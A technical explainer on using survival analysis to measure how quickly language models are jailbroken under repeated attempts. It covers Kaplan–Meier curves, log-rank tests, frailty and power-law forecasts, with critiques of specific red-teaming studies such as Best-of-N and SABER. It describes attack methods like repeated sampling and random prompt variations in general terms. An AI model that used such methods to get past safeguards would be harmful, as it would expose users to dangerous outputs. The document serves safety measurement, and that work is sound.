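*The C-index illusion* (da Silva and Alvares, 2026) explains that this method never gives a lower estimate than Aalen–Johansen, and that the two agree when there are no competing events. Its example of a competing event is early repayment of a loan, after which the borrower can no longer default.

The 42.4% is still a reasonable estimate of the risk without bans, provided the bans were independent of T. Without that assumption, the risk could be anywhere from 28%, if none of the banned attackers would have succeeded, to 82%, if all of them would have.

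Bans can also make a weak model look partly unbreakable. If every attempt has a 10% chance of a jailbreak and there are no bans, every run eventually succeeds. If each attempt also has a 30% chance of a ban, three quarters of runs end in a ban instead, and the cumulative incidence of jailbreaks levels off at 25%.

### Runs that can never fail

Even without bans, some runs might never succeed. Maor Lotan and colleagues set T to infinity if the event never occurs. Talokar and colleagues also use infinity for unbroken runs, but only to mean that no strategy within the budget worked. The two uses are easy to confuse because a run that would succeed on attempt 11 and one that would never succeed have the same record after ten attempts.

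If a share c of runs can never fail, the survival function for all runs is

S(t) = c + (1 − c) × S₁(t),

where S₁(t) is the survival function of the runs that can fail. The curve levels off at c in the long run, but testers see it only up to their budget. Suppose 10 of 100 requests break a model quickly and the other 90 do not. Those 90 might be impossible, or each might have a one-in-100,000 chance of success per attempt. In a test with ten attempts per request, the chance of seeing even one of the 90 break would be under 1% in the second case. After 100,000 attempts per request, about 57 of them would have broken.

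Topol calls Qwen 3 "completely resistant" in one category because none of 20 prompts succeeded in ten attempts each. If all 200 responses had the same chance of being a jailbreak, the 95% upper bound on that chance would be about 1.5%. At that rate, roughly 78% of runs would produce a jailbreak within 100 attempts.

Many requests that looked safe at first have produced harmful answers in much longer tests. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 undisguised harmful requests to five open models. They first collected one answer per request, with the model always picking its most likely next word, and then sampled 10,000 random answers.

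| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, single answer | Requests with at least one in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Judge errors could explain some of the increase. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would, on average, record a false failure for 63% of requests in a test this long. But a judge with that error rate on every model would have flagged far more than 17.9% of the requests to Olmo, so most of the increase for the weaker models is probably real. This increase supports Nguyen and colleagues' suggestion that safety training may give "probabilistic suppression rather than robust behavioral exclusion", making forbidden answers rare without ruling them out.

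In theory, a model that samples from its full range of next words gives every possible text some probability, so no request is strictly impossible. But that probability may be too small to matter, and many systems exclude unlikely words or filter the output.

A success rate that stops rising also does not prove that the remaining requests are impossible to break. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026), Best-of-N reached a 98.0% success rate on a Llama 2 model after 3,600 samples per request and was still at 98.0% after 7,200. A request with a one-in-10,000 chance of being broken per sample would remain unbroken through those extra 3,600 samples about 70% of the time. The far end of such a curve also depends on very few requests. *Escaping Alignment* (2026), which used 10,000 random variations of each prompt, found that beyond a certain number of attempts the measured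 curve reflected only the hardest prompt in the dataset.

Analysts who want to predict beyond the budget must therefore decide whether to allow for impossible requests. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) uses a beta distribution, a flexible distribution over values between 0 and 1, to model how the chance of success varies between prompts. This distribution gives no weight to a chance of exactly zero, so the predicted success rate always approaches 100% as attempts increase. A statistical model that allows for a small share of impossible requests could fit the same data almost as well, but its predicted success rate would level off below 100%.

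## Kaplan–Meier curves for attack attempts

Analysts can estimate the survival function within the budget without assuming its shape, usually with the Kaplan–Meier estimator. In *Nonparametric Estimation from Incomplete Observations*, Kaplan and Meier (1958) had in mind medical studies that lose contact with some patients and vacuum tube tests that end early because a tube gets broken.

### The product-limit estimator

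The survival function is a product of terms 1 − h(u), one for each attempt u. The hazards are unknown, but the records offer an obvious estimate of each one, the share of runs that failed at that attempt among the runs that made it. If r_u runs made attempt u and d_u of them failed at it, the estimated survival function is

Ŝ(t) = (1 − d₁/r₁) × (1 − d₂/r₂) × … × (1 − d_t/r_t).

A run that stops after attempt 4 without a jailbreak counts in r₁ to r₄ but not in later totals. Kaplan and Meier's rule for ties gives the same result, since it places a failure before a censoring that occurs at the same time. This order suits attack attempts because testers see the response to attempt 4 before they decide to stop.

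An attempt with no failures contributes a factor of 1, so only four attempts matter for the eight invented runs.

| Attempt t | Runs making the attempt | Failures | Share surviving it | Ŝ(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 1 | 7/8 | 0.875 |
| 3 | 7 | 1 | 6/7 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 4/5 | 0.60 |
| 8 | 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 0.40 |

The graph is a staircase that drops at each failure and stays level in between. The stops after attempts 4 and 6 cause no drop, but they leave fewer runs under observation, which makes the next drop larger.

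The estimated probability of failure within ten attempts is 60%, compared with a raw success rate of 50%. A procedure by the statistician Bradley Efron, which the reference article *Kaplan–Meier Estimator* describes, explains the difference. Each of the eight runs starts with a weight of 0.125. When run 3 stops after attempt 4, its weight is divided equally among the five runs that lasted longer, so each now has 0.15. When run 5 stops after attempt 6, its 0.15 is divided equally among the remaining three, which brings them to 0.20. The four failures then have weights of 0.125, 0.125, 0.15 and 0.20, which add up to 0.60. This redistribution makes sense only if the stopped runs had the same chance of later failure as the runs that continued.

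The timing of the stops matters as well as their number. Kaplan and Meier give a small example that also has eight items, with four deaths and four losses, but their final survival estimate is 26% instead of 40%. Two of the losses came before the second death, and only two items were left at the last death, which therefore halved the estimate.

The method can also combine batches tested for different lengths of time. In another of Kaplan and Meier's examples, 100 items are tested for two years and 1,000 more for one year. In the first year, 70 of the small batch and 750 of the large batch die. In the second year, 15 of the 30 survivors in the small batch die. All 1,100 items contribute to the estimate of first-year survival, which is 280/1,100, or 25.5%. Second-year survival among the small batch's 30 survivors is 50%, so estimated two-year survival is about 12.7%. Dropping the 250 items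 that survived the one-year test would give 15/850, or 1.8%, which Kaplan and Meier call "an absurd result". Red-teamers could use the same approach by making ten attempts at every request and a hundred at a random sample of requests.

Neither approach extends the curve past the last observation. In the eight-run example, Ŝ is 0.40 up to attempt 10. After that, the true value for these runs could be anywhere from 0 to 0.40.

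### Standard errors, medians and means

Greenwood's formula gives the standard error of the estimate:

SE(t) = Ŝ(t) × √(sum of d_u / (r_u(r_u − d_u)) over attempts u up to t).

At attempt 8 the standard error is 0.40 × √(1/56 + 1/42 + 1/20 + 1/6), or about 0.20. Nearly two thirds of the sum comes from the last failure, when only three runs were left. The right-hand end of a Kaplan–Meier curve is often its least reliable part because few runs remain, so a graph should show how many are left at each point.

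Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.00 to 0.80. *Kaplan–Meier Estimator* recommends calculating the interval on the log(−log S) scale instead. That interval works better in small samples and always stays between 0 and 1. Here it is 0.07 to 0.73. Eight runs are too few to say much about a model.

The Kaplan–Meier median is the first attempt at which Ŝ is 0.5 or lower. For the eight runs it is attempt 8, where the curve drops from 0.60 to 0.40. The median of the four observed failure times (2, 3, 5 and 8) is only 4, because it leaves out every run that ended without a jailbreak. Collecting more runs would not fix this. *Ignoring Censoring* argues more generally that a larger sample doesn't improve methods that ignore censored records.

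If the curve never falls to 0.5, the data do not determine the median, and an analyst can report only that it exceeds the budget. Even when the curve reaches 0.5, the estimate may be very imprecise. For the eight runs, the 95% interval for the median starts at attempt 2 and has no upper limit, because the interval for Ŝ still includes 0.5 when the budget runs out.

A mean has a similar problem, because it depends on failures that nobody has seen. Kaplan and Meier credit J. O. Irwin with the idea of a mean limited to a chosen time, now usually known as the restricted mean. For a budget of ten it is the average of T or 10, whichever is smaller, and it equals the area under the curve up to attempt 10:

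(1 × 2) + (0.875 × 1) + (0.75 × 2) + (0.60 × 3) + (0.40 × 2) = 6.975.

A run would last about seven attempts on average (standard error about 1.1) if testers always continued until the model failed or they reached ten. The plain average of the eight observed times is lower, at 6.0, because two runs stopped early. The average query counts that He and colleagues published are restricted means over 100 queries, because they entered each unbroken run as 100.

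Unlike the median, the restricted mean exists even if most runs never fail. It depends on the chosen limit, so restricted means from two studies are comparable only if both use the same limit. Kaplan and Meier advise reporting the estimated survival at that limit along with the restricted mean.

### When a running count gives the same curve

If every run has the same budget and none stops early, all the runs that survive one attempt go on to the next. The number making attempt u + 1 is then r_u − d_u, and each factor in the product is r_{u+1}/r_u. With n runs at the start,

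Ŝ(t) = (r₂/n) × (r₃/r₂) × … × (r_{t+1}/r_t) = r_{t+1}/n.

The terms in the Kaplan–Meier product cancel, leaving the number of runs still unbroken after attempt t divided by the total number of runs. This is one minus the cumulative success rate, which anyone can get by counting. Greenwood's standard error also reduces to the usual standard error for a proportion, √(Ŝ(1 − Ŝ)/n).

Many automated tests stop every unsuccessful run at the same budget, and for them the Kaplan–Meier estimator adds nothing to a graph of the success rate at each budget. It is useful when unsuccessful runs stop at different times, for example because sessions time out or human testers work for different lengths of time.

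### The log-rank test

Two survival curves will nearly always differ a little by chance. The log-rank test checks whether the difference is larger than chance would explain if both models had the same hazard at every attempt. Bland and Altman (2004), in *The logrank test*, set out the calculation. At each attempt with a failure, the analyst pools the runs still going and divides the failures between the models in proportion to their number of runs. Adding these shares over all attempts gives an expected number of failures, E, for each model. With O as the observed number, the test statistic is

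(O_A − E_A)²/E_A + (O_B − E_B)²/E_B.

If the models are equally strong, the statistic exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time in large samples.

In the earlier hazard example, model A fails on the first attempt in half of all runs and never afterwards, while model B has a steady hazard of 6.7% per attempt. Suppose 100 runs against each model follow these hazards exactly. On the first attempt, A has 50 failures and B has about 7, so the expected number is about 28 each. A then has 50 runs left and B has 93, so A's expected share of the failures is about a third at first and nearly half by attempt 10, although all the later failures are B's. By attempt 10, each model has 50 observed failures, compared with expected totals of about 46 for A and 54 for B. The log-rank statistic is about 0.65, far below the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level.

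The test missed a very large difference because A's excess of early failures almost cancels its lack of later ones. Bland and Altman explain that the test is most likely to find a difference when one group's risk is consistently higher, and they recommend always plotting the curves. Dormuth, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Which test for crossing survival curves?*, also warn that the test can have poor power if the ratio of the hazards changes over time. The log-rank test also gives a p-value but not the size of the difference.

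### Sixty prompts and three small models

Topol applied these tools to the experiment with up to ten identical attempts per prompt. The experiment, which appeared at a 2026 workshop on trustworthy language processing, used Llama 3.2, Phi-3 Mini and Alibaba's Qwen 3, three models that have three to four billion parameters each and can run on a laptop. The 60 prompts came from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, with 20 each on misinformation, illegal activities and general harm. Each attempt started a new conversation.

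A larger Llama model judged the responses on a five-level scale. Topol counted the top two levels as failures. The highest was full compliance, and the next was declining the final goal but giving specific steps towards it.

The table gives the results for all 60 prompts. The last column is calculated from the survival estimates at attempts 5 and 10, which are enough to bound each restricted mean.

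| Model | Prompts that broke it | Ŝ(5) | Ŝ(10) | Median listed by Topol | Restricted mean over ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 6 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 2 | 9.2 to 9.6 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 31 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 2 | 5.8 to 7.8 |
| Qwen 3 | 4 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 6 | 9.6 to 9.8 |

Since every prompt had the same budget and no run stopped early, the survival estimates at attempt 10 equal one minus the success rates. The curves also show when the failures happened. Of Phi-3's 31 failures, 26 came in the first five attempts.

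The log-rank statistic was 24.9 for Phi-3 against Llama and 31.2 for Phi-3 against Qwen, both with p below 0.0001. For Llama against Qwen it was 0.49 (p = 0.48). This value is small because the two models had six and four failures, close to the five or so each expected if they were equally strong.

Topol also compared the models within each category, and four of these nine comparisons had p below 0.05. Three of the four involve Phi-3 and remain significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Phi-3 did worst on misinformation, where 16 of the 20 prompts jailbroke it. The fourth, Llama against Qwen on general harm (p = 0.037), does not remain significant after correction, and is based on four failures for Llama and none for Qwen.

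Phi-3 failed on 43% of prompts within five attempts, compared with 8% for Llama and 3% for Qwen, so it is the worst of the three even for short use. Topol suggests that a model with a high success rate but a rapidly falling hazard, such as Phi-3, may suit "brief, monitored interactions". This advice is doubtful, because a falling hazard means that the risk is concentrated at the start, which a brief interaction includes. Topol also describes Phi-3's early attempts as a window in which its safeguards weaken, but nothing carries over between fresh conversations, and the hazard would fall in the same way if the easy prompts broke first.

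### What the listed medians measure

Topol writes that the medians come from the Kaplan–Meier curves, but Llama's listed median of 2 can describe only the six prompts that jailbroke it. According to the table's note, a dash marks rows with more than half of the prompts censored, yet eight such rows contain a number instead.

The other listed values also fit a median taken only over failures. Llama failed on just one misinformation prompt. The listed median for that row is 7, and the survival estimates place the failure between attempts 6 and 10. Llama's one failure in illegal activities came by attempt 5, and the listed median is 3. Qwen's overall median, listed as 6, is an even better check. The category rows place the middle two of its four failures at attempt 4 or 5 and at attempt 8, which gives a midpoint of 6 or 6.5.

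Only the row for Phi-3 on misinformation lists a value that could also be a Kaplan–Meier median. Its curve has fallen to 0.25 by attempt 5, so a median of 1 is possible.

The mistake changes how the models compare. On misinformation, Topol contrasts Phi-3's median of 1 with "significantly larger" values of 7 for Llama and 8 for Qwen. These values make Qwen look slightly stronger than Llama, although Qwen failed on three of the 20 prompts and Llama on only one, a difference that could easily be chance. The correct entry for both models is "more than 10". The restricted mean would be a better summary for this table because it uses all 60 prompts and clearly separates Phi-3 from the other two.

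When a model rarely fails, a survival curve that stays above 0.90 looks almost flat on a full scale, but cutting off the bottom of the axis exaggerates every drop. In *Survival Analysis Part I*, Clark, Bradburn and colleagues (2003) advise plotting 1 − S(t) in such cases. Talokar and colleagues use the same form for their discovery curves for agents.

### Prompts shared between models

The ordinary log-rank test assumes that all runs are independent, but the 180 runs in Topol's experiment form 60 matched sets of three, because each prompt went to all three models. A prompt that jailbreaks one model is probably more likely to jailbreak the others.

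Ignoring this kind of matching usually makes confidence intervals too wide. Shinozaki, Mansournia and Matsuyama (2017), in *On hazard ratio estimators by proportional hazards models in matched-pair cohort studies*, simulated matched pairs in which the two groups had the same risk. When the analysis ignored the pairing, its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value about 97.7% of the time. This happens because matching removes some of the chance variation between the groups, but the ordinary standard error still includes it.

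Correlation has the opposite effect if related runs all belong to the same model. Suppose testers try one request ten times against one model, a different request ten times against another, and treat the results as 20 independent runs. A difference between the requests would then look like strong evidence of a difference between the models. Newer (2026) notes in *Saddlepoint inference for rank-based k-sample tests in clustered survival trials* that standard rank tests are not valid in the medical version of this problem, where whole clinics receive the same treatment.

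For matched prompts, Shinozaki and colleagues describe a simple alternative, the stratified log-rank test. Let G be the number of prompts that broke the first model earlier than the second, and H the number that broke the second model earlier. Prompts that broke neither, or both at the same attempt, drop out. The statistic is

(G − H)² / (G + H),

and the 5% threshold is again 3.84.

Topol does not list the results prompt by prompt, but the totals are enough to check the main findings. Llama failed on six prompts, so it failed first on at most six. Phi-3 failed on 31, at least 25 of which did not break Llama, so it failed first on at least 25. The statistic is therefore at least 19²/31, or 11.6, with p below 0.001. The same reasoning gives at least 17.1 for Phi-3 against Qwen. For Llama against Qwen, the category totals show that it is at most 2.0. However the analyst handles the pairing,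 Phi-3 is weaker than the other two on these prompts, and the data can't distinguish Llama from Qwen.

The result for Llama and Qwen on general harm looks weaker after this check. G is 4 and H is 0, which gives a statistic of 4.0 and a p-value of 0.046. But the threshold of 3.84 relies on a large-sample approximation, and only four prompts are informative. If each prompt was equally likely to break either model first, the same model would break first on all four 12.5% of the time.

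### Judge errors in the curves

Topol tested the judge on 749 harmful prompts whose responses people had already labelled. The judge's ratings matched the human labels in 76.5% of cases, differed in 17.1% and were inconclusive in 6.4%. Topol chose it over a Qwen model whose ratings differed in 18.0% of cases and were inconclusive more often.

The 17.1% combines false alarms, which lower a survival curve, and missed failures, which raise it. The false-alarm rate in the experiment must have been much lower, because a judge that wrongly flagged 17.1% of safe responses would have ended about 85% of runs within ten attempts even if the model never failed, and Qwen's recorded failure rate was 7%. But a false-alarm rate of 1% would still end 9.6% of such runs, or about six prompts out of 60. Llama's six recorded failures and Qwen's four could therefore all be judge errors, but Phi-3's 31 are too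 many for a false-alarm rate that low.

*Escaping Alignment* suggests that judge errors are a realistic concern when testers sample many times. The researchers hand-labelled 500 responses by a small Qwen model from a test that used 10,000 variations of each prompt and two automated judges, Granite and the HarmBench classifier. Only 14% of the responses flagged by Granite were harmful, compared with 79% of those flagged by HarmBench and 88% of those flagged by both. But HarmBench caught only 30% of the harmful responses that at least one judge had flagged, while Granite caught 85%. A survival curve based on Granite alone would therefore fall too early, and one based on HarmBench alone would probably fall too late.

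Topol's experiment recorded only 41 failures across the three models, so a person could read every response that ended a run and see how many of the drops in the curves were genuine. Finding the failures that the judge missed would take longer, because they could be anywhere among the more than a thousand responses it labeled safe.

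## Why the risk per attempt falls, and what it implies beyond the tested budget

The fall in Phi-3's hazard over Topol's ten attempts could mean that the model becomes more resistant under repeated attack, or only that the easy prompts succeeded first. What happens after the last tested attempt depends heavily on which explanation is right.

### Easy prompts break first

Suppose each prompt has its own probability p of producing a jailbreak, and p is the same at every attempt. The prompt then survives n independent attempts with probability (1 − p)^n. For a prompt drawn at random from a collection, the survival function is the average of these probabilities:

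S(n) = mean of (1 − p)^n.

The pooled hazard is the average p of the prompts that are still unbroken. Prompts with a high p tend to be broken early, so this average falls.

In an invented collection, 10% of the prompts are weak, with p = 0.5, and 90% are strong, with p = 0.001.

| Attempt | Weak prompts among those still unbroken | Pooled hazard | S after the attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5.1% | 94.9% |
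| 2 | 5.3% | 2.7% | 92.3% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 1.5% | 91.0% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 0.45% | 89.9% |
| 11 | 0.01% | 0.11% | 89.0% |
| 100 | 0% | 0.10% | 81.4% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 0.10% | 33.1% |

The hazard falls about 50-fold in ten attempts, although no prompt becomes any safer. Within 1,000 attempts, 67% of all prompts fail. A tester who stops at attempt 10 may decide that the remaining prompts are safe, because the survival curve appears to have levelled off near 89%.

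The size of each fall has an exact formula. If V(n) is the variance of p among the prompts that reach attempt n, then

h(n) − h(n + 1) = V(n) / (1 − h(n)).

In the example, the pooled hazard drops from 5.1% on the first attempt to 2.7% on the second, a difference of 0.0224/0.949, or about 2.4 percentage points. A variance cannot be negative, so under these assumptions the pooled hazard never rises. If the observed hazard rises by more than chance would explain, the risk for individual prompts must be changing.

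Statisticians call unobserved differences in risk "frailty", a term that *Long-Term Dagum-PVF Frailty Regression Model* (2023) credits to Vaupel and colleagues. In the usual model, a person with frailty z has z times the baseline hazard, and survival is the average of exp(−zH₀(t)), where H₀(t) is the cumulative baseline hazard at time t. Setting z = −log(1 − p) and H₀(n) = n gives the formula for prompts. *Shared Frailty Models Based on Cancer Data* (2021) says that frailty can explain decreasing hazards, and that analysts who ignore it will increasingly underestimate individual risk over time. In the example, a weak prompt that survived ten attempts would still have a 50% chance of breaking at attempt 11, when the pooled hazard is 0.11%.

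Selection can even hide a real increase in risk. *Rescheduled, not redefined* (2026), a study of old-age mortality, points out that a population's hazard could fall while every individual's hazard rises. The same could happen with prompts. If the strong prompts' risk doubled over the first ten attempts, from 0.1% to 0.2%, the pooled hazard would still fall from 5.1% to about 0.2%.

### Phi-3's "vulnerability window"

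After five attempts, 34 of Topol's 60 prompts had not broken Phi-3. Five of those 34 broke it in the next five attempts, whereas about 15 would have done so under a constant pooled hazard, so the hazard probably fell. Topol places the vulnerability window at attempts 1 to 6.

At least two populations of prompts, in which each prompt's p stays constant, would reproduce those counts. In one, 54% of prompts have a 28% chance of success per attempt and the rest can never succeed. In the other, p varies smoothly between prompts, following a beta distribution with parameters of about 0.25 and 0.87. The model does not weaken in either case. The two are indistinguishable at attempts 5 and 10, but after 100 attempts 46% of prompts would still be unbroken in the first and 28% in the second. After 1,000 attempts, the figures would be 46% and 16%.

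Topol suggests context resets during the window as a defence, but the early failures happened even though every attempt began in a new conversation. Resets might help in a long conversation, where earlier messages can affect later answers, but this experiment provides no evidence about that. Topol also proposes that red teams save compute by looking for prompts with a high early hazard instead of running thousands of trials. This can find some failures, but it leaves out the prompts that determine how well the model resists a patient attacker.

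A small change to the protocol would distinguish the two explanations. If testers made all 10 attempts on every prompt, even after a jailbreak, they could compare the success rates at attempts 1 and 10 over the same 60 prompts. If easy prompts alone explain the fall, the two rates should be equal, apart from chance. Topol stopped testing each prompt at its first success, so this comparison can't be made from the existing data.

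### Power laws and exponential decay

The beta distribution gives the mixture formula a convenient form. It has two parameters, α and β, and its density is proportional to p^(α − 1) × (1 − p)^(β − 1). A small α puts many prompts close to p = 0. Averaging (1 − p)^n over this distribution gives

S(n) = Γ(α + β)Γ(β + n) / (Γ(β)Γ(α + β + n)),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that are not whole. The pooled hazard is simpler:

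h(n) = α / (α + β + n − 1).

It falls roughly in proportion to 1/n. For large n, S(n) is approximately a constant times n^(−α), which is a power law.

A power law falls far more slowly than the exponential decay that a single p would produce. Suppose 10% of prompts are unbroken after 100 attempts. If all prompts have the same p, 1% will remain unbroken after 200 attempts and one in ten billion after 1,000. Under a power law with α = 0.5, about 7% will remain after 200 attempts and 3% after 1,000.

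*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), which introduced the Best-of-N attack, fitted its results to the power law −log(ASR) = aN^(−b), where ASR is the attack success rate after N attempts. The left side is close to S(N) once most prompts have broken. The fit was meant to forecast the success rate from a tenth as many samples.

This result was puzzling, because repeated independent attempts on any one prompt should give exponential decay. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) used the data from that study and found that individual prompts did follow exponential curves and only their average followed a power law. They also proved that, for large N, the average follows a power law with exponent b if the density of p near zero behaves like p^(b − 1), and that the converse holds under mild conditions. After n attempts, most of the unbroken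 prompts have a p of about 1/n or less, so the number of prompts with such small values determines the rest of the curve.

Llama 3 8B was an exception in the original data because the attack success rate against it rose faster than any power law. Schaeffer and colleagues explain that all 159 prompts jailbroke it within the sampling budget, so it lacked the group of very hard prompts that a power law requires.

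Their explanation also shows why extrapolation is difficult. A test with 100 attempts per prompt can hardly distinguish p = 0.001 from p = 0.00001, because both usually produce no successes. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore use the number of prompts below the test's resolution without guessing p for each one, much as a survival analyst uses censored runs. On synthetic data, the relative error of this method's exponent estimates was about a tenth of that from fitting a straight line to the success curve. But they still have to assume the shape of the distribution below the test's resolution.

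### Predicting 1,000 attempts from 100

The best-documented forecasting method for jailbreaks is SABER, the beta-distribution method from *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. Testers make n attempts at each request and count the successes, and the method chooses the α and β that make those counts most likely. This is better than treating each observed success share as the true p, because a share based on a few attempts is noisy. The preferred version then starts from the observed share of unbroken requests and extends it:

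predicted S(N) = observed S(n) × (n/N)^α.

The researchers tested SABER on 159 HarmBench requests, with three attacks, two target models and two judges, giving 12 combinations. They made 10,000 attempts per request to establish the true success rates, then drew 100 of those attempts to predict the success rate at 1,000 attempts. The predictions missed by 1.66 percentage points on average. A simple baseline missed by 12.04 points because it treated each request's observed success rate as its true rate, so it counted any request with no successes in 100 attempts as unbreakable.

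The estimates also explain why the ranking of attacks can change as the budget grows. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack by a specially trained model had a fitted α of 0.16 and a fitted average success rate of about 27% on the first attempt. For random text changes, the figures were 0.37 and 15%. A tenfold increase in attempts leaves about 69% of the remaining requests unbroken with the trained attacker and 43% with random changes. In the measured results, the random changes overtook the trained attacker at 15 attempts. One passage in the paper wrongly associates a small α with rapidly growing risk.

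An average error of 1.66 points is impressive, but errors can look deceptively small when success rates are close to 100%. In the worst case, SABER predicted a success rate of 82.5% when the true rate was 88.6%. This is an error of about six points, but it means that SABER overestimated the share of unbroken requests by about half (17.5% instead of 11.4%). The predictions were too low in nine of the 12 combinations, so a developer who relied on them would underestimate the risk more often than overestimate it.

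The beta distribution passed the researchers' goodness-of-fit checks in nine combinations. In the other three, they found too many requests that almost never or almost always succeeded. They also describe a version that sets aside a share of unbreakable requests. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, fitted such a version to 100 requests, each sent 100 times to Llama 3.1 8B with a self-checking defence. The fitted success rate after 100 attempts was 55.3%, but the measured rate was 67.0%. The forecast for 1,000 attempts was 64.5%, still below the rate measured at 100. Zhang, Liu and colleagues drew no conclusion about larger budgets. Because their fitting procedure was simpler than SABER's and did not start from the observed rate, their result does not directly test the preferred version.

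A separate difficulty is that with so few successful jailbreaks, the estimated growth in risk depends heavily on where they happen to fall. When the researchers tested Gemma, a Google model, with the same defence, only about 22 of 10,000 responses were jailbreaks, spread over 15 requests. When they repeated the test with another random seed and on different hardware, the rate per response hardly changed, but the number of requests with a jailbreak fell to eight.

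### Does the growth become exponential?

A power law requires some prompts with p arbitrarily close to zero. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, a study from Harvard's Kempner Institute, consider what happens if even the safest prompt has some minimum risk, p_min. Starting from the same mixture formula, and assuming a regular distribution of risks near the minimum, they derive for large n

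S(n) ≈ C × n^(−ν) × e^(−μn), with μ = −log(1 − p_min).

Here C is a constant, and ν depends on how many prompts lie close to the minimum. If p_min is zero, the last factor is 1 and the power law remains. If p_min is 1%, that factor reduces S after 1,000 attempts to about 0.004% of its power-law value.

In Halder and colleagues' experiments on Llama and OLMo models, the success rate of harmful requests alone grew approximately polynomially, so the unbroken share fell as a power law. Adding a strong attack could introduce the exponential factor. This was clear in the small Llama 3.2 3B, while a stronger GPT model stayed close to a power law even under attack. They suggest this is because a weak attack leaves some of the safest requests with almost no chance of success, whereas a strong one gives all of them an appreciable chance.

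*Escaping Alignment* disputes both growth laws. Because the far end of a measured curve reflects only the hardest prompt in the dataset, it will look exponential whatever the wider population of prompts is like. When the study computed curves for random subsets of its 400 prompts, the exponential part began later in larger subsets, as this explanation predicts. The attack was random noise, so the result doesn't rule out a genuine minimum risk under the stronger attacks that Halder and colleagues used. They could apply the same check to their own data.

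The exponent was not constant before that point either, rising from 0.1 at two attempts to more than 2 at several hundred. *Escaping Alignment* replaces the beta distribution with one in which the logarithm of p is roughly normal across prompts, so extremely small values are rarer and the exponent gradually increases. For two Qwen models, its predictions of the unbroken share at up to 10,000 attempts were typically off by a factor of about 1.2, compared with 1.7 and nearly 2 for the beta distribution. A rising exponent would also make forecasts with a fixed α too low, and most of SABER's errors are in that direction.

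However, the study fitted its model to 30,000 responses per prompt (300 to each of 100 variations) and used it to predict a test with only 10,000. The result is therefore better evidence about the shape of the curve than about how little testing a developer would need.

*Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* proposes another form, in which attack success approaches a ceiling exponentially as the attacker uses more computation. These curves can look similar over a short range and diverge later, as the two fits to Phi-3 did. Anyone publishing a forecast should therefore show results from more than one growth law and test them on a subset of prompts with a much larger budget.

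Other methods depend less on a growth law. Angell and colleagues estimate very small values of p by importance sampling. They create an unsafe version of the target model, which produces harmful answers more often, and weight each answer by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the unsafe one. This gives a direct estimate for a particular request, but it requires a suitable unsafe version and access to both probabilities. Davidov and colleagues calculate lower predictive bounds without assuming any growth law.

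### No failures in 300 attempts

When every attempt fails to jailbreak the model, the data still limit how large p can be. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which the chance of no failures in n independent attempts falls to 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If none of 300 attempts succeeds, the exact 95% upper bound on the risk per attempt is 0.99%. Medical researchers approximate this bound with the rule of three, which divides 3 by the number of attempts and gives 1% here. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule for samples of more than 30. With ten attempts, the rule gives 30%, while the exact bound is 26%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends instead a formula that allows other confidence levels. At 99% confidence, the bound for 300 attempts rises to about 1.5%.

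The bound is an upper limit on the risk, not an estimate of it. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that regulators use the rule to assign frequencies to rare side effects, which can make some of them appear more common than they are. For jailbreaks, it is more dangerous to think the risk is lower than it is. If p were 1%, another 300 attempts would produce at least one jailbreak about 95% of the time. Testers would need about three million attempts without a jailbreak to lower the bound to one in a million.

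The meaning of the 1% depends on how testers spread the attempts. If they send one request 300 times, it applies only to that request. If they send 300 randomly chosen requests once each, it applies to the average risk across the population of requests, and a few requests could still succeed every time. If they send 30 requests ten times each, the attempts are not 300 independent draws from the population, because repeated attempts at a request share the same p. For example, if 5% of requests always succeed, a random sample of 30 would miss all of them about 21% of the time. A bound that allows for any mix of risks across requests has to use the 30 requests as its sample size, which gives 9.5%.

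The earlier bound of 1.5% for Qwen 3 assumed that all 200 responses had the same chance of being a jailbreak. If that chance differs between prompts, and the 20 prompts Topol used are a random sample, the average risk for a new prompt could be as high as 14%.

Repeated attempts must also differ from one another. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang and colleagues found that one set of 100 attempts per request had used identical prompts and settings that made the model's answers almost deterministic, so the 100 attempts were in effect one. They corrected the settings and repeated the whole experiment. They recommend checking what share of the responses are distinct, although a filter that returns the same refusal each time will lower that share for a harmless reason.

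Missed jailbreaks weaken the bound too. If a judge detects only 30% of harmful answers, as the HarmBench classifier did in one hand-labelled sample, no recorded failures in 300 attempts is compatible with a true risk of about 3.3% per attempt.

### Attackers who adapt

The mixture formula assumes that p stays the same for each request, but real attackers try to increase it. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* reports higher success when attackers combine repeated sampling with improvements to the prompt. The growth law in *Escaping Alignment* explicitly excludes attacks that revise the prompt step by step.

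Suppose an attacker makes 300 attempts, each with a 0.1% chance of success, and all of them fail, which would happen 74% of the time. The attacker then discovers a method that works 20% of the time. The chance that at least one of the next ten attempts succeeds is now 89%. The 1% bound from the first 300 attempts is valid only for the old method.

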